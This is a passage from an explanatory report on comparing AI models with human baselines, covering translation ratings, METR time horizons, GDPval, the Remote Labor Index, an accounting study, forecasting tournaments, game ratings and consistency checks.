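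When six language models rated the translations without seeing the rules, all six scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human translator. People noticed more than the models did, but they also missed things. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 bilingual annotators rate a sample both with and without the rules, and seeing the rules changed their ratings considerably.

| Average rating by annotators | Without the rules | With the rules |
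|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 68 |

The gap grew from 4 points to 23. The annotators may have missed real errors until they read the rules, in which case ordinary human ratings make strong models look closer to human performance than they are. Or the rules may have led them to care about details they had reasonably considered minor. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may weigh a problem differently from the contributor who wrote the rule. The example of the nurses supports the first explanation, since the Czech sentence gives them the wrong sex.

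The models mostly struggled to notice the problem. Their average pass rate rose from 7% to 90% when the researchers showed them the rules before they translated, but only to 13% when they had to write their own rules first. A judge that can't see what makes a sentence difficult will miss the same mistake as the translator, so a human or AI rater of similar ability is a poor check on a strong model.

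### When experts disagree about the answer

Translators can point to a mistranslated word, but when an expert judges which research project is more promising, there may be nothing to check that opinion against except another expert's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, made up of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred.

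Ten researchers gave scores from 1 to 5 to proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them rated each group of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but 49% across all judgements, so talking alone didn't produce a consensus.

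For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. To estimate this, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. Agreement was 83% when the same other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met this condition.

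The 77% figure measures how often a second researcher agreed with the label, not how often researchers are right, because the labels are opinions too. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the label and the second researcher each identify it with probability q, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77, which gives q = 87%. A perfect judge would then score 87% on the benchmark. That score would be higher if the labels are more accurate than the second opinions, as the filtering was meant to ensure. But if researchers share the same fashions and blind spots, they could agree often and still be wrong.

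The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin around a score of 50% is about 10 points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the best score would still have been about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5's result wasn't luck, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and a second version of the test showed a similar rise.

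Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although they do very well on general tests of AI agents. A low score could be noise, but it could also mean that the judge has consistent standards that differ from those of these ten researchers. Baig and colleagues found one such difference in the models they tested. Raters were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did. When the team removed the question, the models' scores rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

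A commenter on the *TASTE* post objects that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. That seems a fair criticism of the benchmark as a measure of research judgement, but it matters less if the aim is to find out whether a model could replace quick feedback from a colleague.

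Researchers can test how much a result depends on the choice of experts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to judge whether research proposals are sound. Its original labels come from reviews at a machine learning conference, and experts then relabelled some of the proposals after reading only the proposal text. The researchers score the same model predictions against both sets of labels, and again on just the proposals where the two sets agree. If a model's score changes a lot from one set to the other, the difference must come from the people who supplied the labels.

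### What studies of human ratings leave out

Readers can judge a human rating only if they know who gave it and how. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 recent papers from language-research conferences in which people evaluated longer texts written by models, excluding translations. They checked each paper for 20 details that another team would want to know to interpret or repeat the evaluation, and counted even a brief mention. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of these details.

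| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Calculation of how many ratings were needed | 0% |

These percentages are approximate because the reviewers were also human raters, and they agreed on 81% of yes-or-no items in a check. Not every detail is relevant to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most papers to report 15 or 16.

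The last row of the table matters most for claims of parity. Among papers that gave the figures, the typical evaluation used three raters and 170 texts. If raters truly preferred human work 55% of the time, a study would need about 780 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. With 170, it would usually find no significant difference, which Microsoft defines as human parity.

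Only 6% of the papers described filtering out bad ratings, for example with attention checks. Filtering can catch copied labels, as it did in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that process images. The researchers asked people to label models' answers and had each confirm that they hadn't used AI. One file of labels was an exact copy of another, so the researchers discarded it. If they had kept both, the two raters would have appeared to agree perfectly.

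## How are models compared with human working time and finished work?

A benchmark score gives little idea of how much work a model could take over, because a model could score 90% on questions that each take a person ten seconds or ten days. Some evaluators therefore measure tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. Others compare a model's finished spreadsheet, report or video with one that a professional made.

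### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the best-known measure based on working time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This measure, a model's 50% time horizon, is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model is expected to complete 50% of the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

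In an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein describes some of the tasks used to compare models with human working time. One of the shortest is to identify which of a few files is likely to contain a password. Writing a short script to process a data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Machine learning engineers need about eight hours to do decently well at repairing a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled.

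METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than they would raise the ordinary average. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 50, the geometric mean is √(2 × 50) = 10 hours, while the ordinary average is 26.

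Next, the model attempts every task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(s·log₂(t/h))),

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how fast success falls each time the task gets twice as long.

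Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than that horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, or about 48 minutes.

| Predicted success | Human time | Human time if people were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
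| 80% | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 23% | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 8% | 64 hours | 32 hours |

The last column shows what would happen if METR had timed people who worked twice as fast. The model would succeed and fail on the same tasks, but its time horizon would halve, because the horizon depends partly on how fast the people work.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 4-hour horizon may finish a 4-hour task in well under an hour. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be very different. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people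 between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

Each task also has to be a single, connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

### Whose working time is it?

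METR's contractors are skilled, but they are new to each task. An employee who wrote the code would often be much quicker because they already know where things are and what has been tried. METR acknowledges that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as 2 hours for a new hire or a freelancer. A model with an 8-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

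Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose that, besides the two people who took 2 and 8 hours, a third gave up after 10. METR would still record 4 hours. If the third person would have finished after 20 hours, the geometric mean for all three would be 6.8 hours. Rein acknowledges that failures contain information about difficulty, and mentions survival analysis, a method used in medical research when some people's outcomes are still unknown at the end of a study. But he thinks METR would need more people per task to use it well.

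Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raises a more basic problem with timing only those who succeed. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes most people a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, but far fewer people do. The two tasks look equally hard when judged only by time. Rein replies that METR wants to separate length from expertise, because models could already answer questions that few people could, but failed at long, ordinary tasks. That aim is reasonable, but it means a time horizon does not measure how rare a skill is.

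A different proposal is to compare models with people's own success rates. If only 60% of the professionals who attempt 8-hour tasks finish them, a model that finishes 50% is close to the human rate, although "50% reliable" sounds poor. Researchers could also fit the same curve to people's results and calculate a human time horizon. Without such an adjustment, the comparison leaves out people's failures and treats them as if they always succeed.

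The usual objection to using contractors' raw success rate as the human level is that contractors have poor incentives to finish. Someone who has spent six hours on an unfamiliar bug may earn more by abandoning it and starting another paid task, whereas an employee responsible for the software would have to keep going or ask a colleague. A low success rate could then reflect the contract terms more than the contractors' ability. This is a good reason not to use the raw rate, but a weaker reason to ignore failures altogether, since some contractors presumably gave up because the task was too hard for them.

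ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

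The doubling time is more robust because it depends on ratios. If every human time is double the true time, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. But the growth estimate is wrong if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the times are correct for 10-minute tasks but double the true time for 10-hour ones. Models that appear to have progressed from 10 minutes to 10 hours, or 5.9 doublings, have progressed by only 4.9, so the true doubling time is 20% longer than it appears. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. Faster people would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the published trend would understate progress.

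### Long tasks with few human times

Longer tasks are the most relevant to current models, but they have the least human data. Version 1.1 of METR's time horizons expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the 14 in the original set, and the remaining times are estimates. One such task, according to Rein, is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of an old algorithm for scrambling data.

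The new set of tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. Most of the difference came from the choice of tasks and from chance, and a small part came from a change of testing software. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new version better overall.

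A tenfold increase in human time does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This method also predicted models' results better than METR's method did. A long straight line on METR's chart can therefore include stretches in which models improved by quite different amounts.

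By early 2026, the best models could do too many of the hardest tasks to fix the curve's position, which requires failures as well as successes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier, so the chart suggested a sudden acceleration that the data couldn't confirm. When METR added a version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

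### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. The lengths of these longer tasks are estimates. Measuring them would be very expensive, since timing three people on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work.

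Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. METR's original trend, a doubling about every seven months, would multiply it by only 3.3. These rates come from different tasks and periods, so comparing them doesn't reliably measure acceleration, but they don't suggest that progress has slowed.

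A program can check the result of most of these tasks. METR also tested work whose quality people have to judge. In one task, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Training can't reward models for passing a simple check on this kind of work, which may explain part of the difference.

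Models have made some progress on judgement, though. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier the best models were "clearly below the bar". A design could presumably meet METR's standard and still not be one its staff would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. One reason is that nobody can place a piece of judgement on the scale by timing alone, since a person might spend two hours choosing a research direction whether the choice is good or poor.

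### How agents do on OpenAI's own research tasks

Some companies now measure how well agents do the work their employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

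Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of 2 to 4 hours, far below what METR's result of about a working week would suggest. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

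Because of this variation, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the models. Suppose half the tasks were monitoring training runs and half were writing code for running models. At the rates above, agents would complete 52% of them. If researchers noticed that agents were better at monitoring and raised its share to three quarters, the rate would rise to about 66% with the same model. Researchers could also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as models improved.

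A logistic curve through each month's two rates helps compare these figures with METR's. Each rate is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The calculation is rough because two points can't show whether the curve fits.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

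By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve far below two hours.

The writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

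Part of that gap arises because METR's hours are those of a skilled person new to the task, whereas OpenAI's tasks come from people who already know the project. Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. A tenfold difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The benchmark side of the comparison is also indirect, because Naam predicts it from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

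The remaining difference still matters. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and its earlier work found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. A program might pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to maintain. Naam is right that a one-week horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over a week of an employee's work, as METR itself says. But calling the chart wrong goes too far, since the two datasets measure different tasks in different kinds of human hours. OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth, though somewhat slower than METR's. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have meant nearly a fourfold increase over the same seven months, compared with 2.6-fold in the rough calculation.

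### Comparing finished work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Evaluators can also judge whether a model's work is as good as a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, does this for 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, and each task comes with a finished piece of human work. An average task takes a person about seven hours. A task might be to produce a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan from supplied files.

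Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's work with the human's, without knowing which is which, and judge the model's to be better, as good or worse. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human's work in just under 48% of comparisons. GPT-5 did so in about 39%. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and 85% for GPT-5.5 in April.

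Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as a professional would score above 50%. If graders called 20% of comparisons a tie, each would win 40% and the model would score 60%. An 85% score is still far above that, so the later models were clearly ahead on these tasks. But the grades are noisy, since two graders agreed only about 71% of the time. The blinding may also be imperfect, because people who see a lot of AI-written work can learn to recognise its style.

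The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including video animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost about $630, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. It succeeds if evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

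Manus, the best agent in the first test, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six of 240). Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, later succeeded on 3.75% (nine of 240). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both results come from models that are now about a year old, so they are a poor guide to what the best current agents could do.

Even so, Claude Opus 4.1 matched professionals in nearly half of comparisons, while Manus, available at about the same time, almost never did. Several differences between the tests help explain this gap.

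| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | tasks that professionals wrote for the test, based on their jobs | projects that freelancers had sold |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Common formats | documents, spreadsheets, slides | video, audio, 3D models, designs, software |
| Condition for success | at least as good as one professional's work | acceptable to a client and at least as good as the freelancer's work |
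| Best early result | 48% | 2.5% |

The format of the work probably matters a lot. A model trained mainly on text may write a good report but be unable to detect jerky motion in its animation or a mismatch between two views of a building. Many failures in the Remote Labor Index were fairly basic, such as corrupted files, missing parts or plainly amateur work.

Longer projects also give an agent more chances to make a serious error. An agent that gets each part right 90% of the time would finish 20 parts without a mistake only 12% of the time, compared with 59% for 5 parts. A client may reject the whole project over one wrong part. A grader comparing two documents can be more forgiving, because a model's report with one mistake may still be better than a professional's report with two.

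This also means a low score on the Remote Labor Index isn't good evidence that progress will be slow. If the same agent improved from 90% to 99% on each part, its success rate on 20-part projects would rise from 12% to 82%. The improvement on GDPval could look much smaller over the same period, because the best models already score close to the top of its scale.

Both tests leave out much of what happens around the finished work. The model receives a complete brief, while a freelancer might spend the first day finding out what the client wants. In GDPval, the model gets one attempt and can't ask for clarification. A professional might notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing, but neither test gives much credit for noticing this.

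### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

In its accounting test, Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI projects, gave people and models the same work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how 12 licensed accountants attempted four tasks based on closing a company's books at the end of a month. They had to find the right figures in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

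Claude was also much faster. It finished each attempt in under 10 minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and 3 hours. Barton puts the cost of each requirement met at $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for an accountant without AI. That comparison presumably excludes the cost of having someone check Claude's work, which a company would probably want to do before relying on the accounts.

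Only twelve people were tested, but the difference is large, and even the best accountant's result, about 90%, was below Claude's. The use of only four tasks is a greater limitation. Claude's 20 perfect attempts are impressive, but an agent that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching them, even if every attempt were independent. Repeated attempts at the same four tasks are not independent evidence about accounting in general.

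The low human score also depends on the design of the tasks, which were originally written to defeat AI models and include realistic requirements that are easy to miss. Because these requirements build on one another, overlooking a single number can spoil much of the final table. If six of a table's ten figures depend on one early total, someone who gets only that total wrong could score 40% or less despite doing most of the work correctly. A score of 37% therefore doesn't mean that accountants get 63% of a real company's books wrong. The task writers expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so the result didn't surprise them.

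In an office, an accountant could ask a colleague where a figure came from, or remember how the company handled it last month. Mercor used simplified versions of its benchmark tasks and removed such help. Barton acknowledges that the tasks favour what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and leave out talking to clients and working out which questions to ask. The result is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 outperforms these accountants at well-defined work with files, but weak evidence that it could replace an accountant.

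Mercor sells data and expert work to AI developers, and the tasks come from its own accounting benchmark, so it benefits commercially from the publicity that a striking comparison between people and AI brings. Barton is fairly open about the study's limits and says Mercor considered not publishing the result because people might misinterpret it. A repeat by a group without a stake in the benchmark, with accountants working on files from a company they know, would be more convincing.

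Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but Claude's perfect scores left no room for a person to improve on them. Scores on these tasks had changed quickly. OpenAI's o3 first passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later scored about 69%. Barton adds that some newer benchmark tasks take many experts tens of hours to build, and one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help.

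## What can serve as the reference when models exceed the available people?

Once a model outperforms skilled people, as Claude Opus 5 did on Mercor's accounting tasks, their work is no longer a good guide to the model's remaining mistakes. To find those mistakes, or to compare the model with a stronger one, evaluators need a standard that doesn't depend on what the available people can do. Computer-checked proofs, future events, contests between models and tests for contradictions can each supply part of that standard, but people still have to decide what to ask and what the results mean.

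### Proof checkers and the meaning of a theorem

A proof checker such as Lean takes a formal statement and a proof, and tests whether every step follows from fixed rules. It can do this even for a proof that no person has time to read, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be. The score doesn't depend on any mathematician's ability, so a model can surpass all of them and still get full credit.

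The checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose you want a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. You could ask for a proof that for every whole number n, starting from 0, there is a whole number p such that

p > n, and both p and p + 2 are prime.

Now suppose that the person who formalises this writes instead

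if p > n, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

Setting p = 0 always satisfies the second version, because 0 is never greater than n and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. A model could prove it in one line, and Lean would accept the proof even though it would establish nothing about primes.

Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and make sure the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. In the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, mathematicians already had a blow-up with a force that wasn't smooth. If the formal definition of "smooth" were too loose, the checker could accept a much less important result.

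Proof checking works for mathematics, and for software if someone can specify exactly what the program must do. It doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving, and nobody can write a formal statement of what counts as good advice for the patient with a stiff neck.

### Forecasts scored by what happens

Predictions about the future don't need a human answer key. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which people and AI systems give probabilities for events over the following weeks or months. Nobody knows the answers at the time, so the models can't have seen them in training (Metaculus, 2026).

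The scoring starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why the probability itself would be a bad score. Under that rule, if you forecast whether a fair die will land on six, you would score better on average by saying 5% than by giving the true chance of about 17%. With the logarithm, the true chance gives the best average score.

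To compare two teams on a question with fixed options, Metaculus in effect calculates

100 × (ln p_bots − ln p_Pros),

where each p is the probability that the team gave to the actual outcome. When Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, its professional forecasters, or Pros, said 78% and the bots said 20%. He didn't attend, so the Pros had given the actual outcome 22% and the bots had given it 80%. The bots' score would be 100 × ln(0.80/0.22), or about +129.

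*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. The Pros led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). In spring 2025, they had led by 20.03 points.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
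| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (worked out from the p-value) |

If the Pros gave the actual outcome an 80% probability, a 20-point gap would mean that the bots gave it about 65%. A 0.26-point gap would mean that the bots gave it 79.8%.

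Microsoft's claim of parity in translation also relied on finding no significant difference, and the same caution applies here. Metaculus warned readers not to confuse its spring 2026 result with a tie. But the intervals for both 2026 tournaments exclude anything close to a 20-point gap, which is much better evidence of similar ability than a lack of significance alone. At the spring 2026 level of noise, reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 1,300 questions instead of 99.

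A near-tie scored against real events is more informative than the same score against a human answer key. If the Pros' forecasts had been the key, the bots would have lost marks for being right about Musk. The Pros' misconceptions don't affect how events turn out, so either team can outscore the other. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the averages close together.

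Other features of the design make the comparison more convincing. In the 2025 and spring 2026 tournaments, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and chose the bot team using questions that the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions it shared with the Pros. But the two groups worked under unequal conditions. In spring 2025, the Pros had two days per question and could discuss it with one another, while each question was open to bots for only two hours.

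In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. The team result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 trailed the Pros by 12.08 points.

Other tests also suggest that the gap has nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results on the institute's own benchmark, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, a contest open to people and machines. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head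 tests.

People still choose the forecasting questions and decide what counts as the event happening. The choice of questions also affects how impressive a score is. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise means little, so forecasters can only be judged against one another. Comparing a score with a human group's makes it easier to interpret, but the interpretation depends on the group. In a Reuters analysis of fantasy football, where players earn points from real matches, seven chatbot-run teams averaged 499 points over eight rounds. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) reports that this was level with the human average of 502, but about 75 points below the average of the top 1,000 players.

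### Contests between models

Two models can also play each other at chess or Go, where the rules decide the winner and nobody has to judge the moves. A standard rating system assumes that player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If you added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the formula would make exactly the same predictions. A rating of 3,500 is therefore not informative about human ability unless people, or programs already rated against people, have played in the same pool. ChessFormer had a human scale because the researchers had matched its opponent's difficulty levels to Lichess ratings.

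Rankings also change when only the competition changes. Metaculus entered a bot running GPT-4o, with small changes, in four successive tournaments. It came 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, most likely because its rivals improved. But the best bots didn't clearly gain on the Pros between the first and last of these tournaments, and the bots' rankings alone couldn't have shown that.

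Human players become less useful for anchoring a rating scale as models get stronger. A person rated 800 points below a model should score about 1% against it, so even 100 games would give only a rough estimate of the gap. Evaluators can connect people to the strongest model through a chain of intermediate ones, but this assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to others, which it may not. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) cites research in which Go programs far stronger than people lost to simple strategies designed to beat them.

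Unlike a game, a chatbot conversation has no rules that determine a winner. The public leaderboard LMArena ranks chatbots by which of two answers people prefer, so its comparisons have the same limits as other human ratings.

### Contradictions as evidence of error

Evaluators can sometimes find a model's mistakes without knowing the right answers. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure must be wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through. Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They look for a rule that any set of true answers must obey, ask the model related questions, and check whether its answers break the rule.

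Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. For 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, and for 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A beginner could recognise these contradictions without knowing which score was right.

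Fluri and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's language models on forecasting questions. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
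| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a separate test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail in 78 of 1,560 cases but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method doesn't depend on how strong the model is.

If a model fails a check, it made a mistake somewhere, provided that the rule applies, but passing is much weaker evidence that its answers are right. For example, a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the first two checks in the table, even though those forecasts are useless. Models can also improve on one check without becoming more consistent overall. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%.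 But contradictions between answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the model did no better on Bayes' rule.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They measure a contradiction by how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader could sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. (The actual measure lets prices move as the trader bets, so the guaranteed profit is smaller.)

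How well the checks tracked accuracy varied widely. One check requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both. Across models, violations of this check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the simpler check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. The test covered only a limited range of models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

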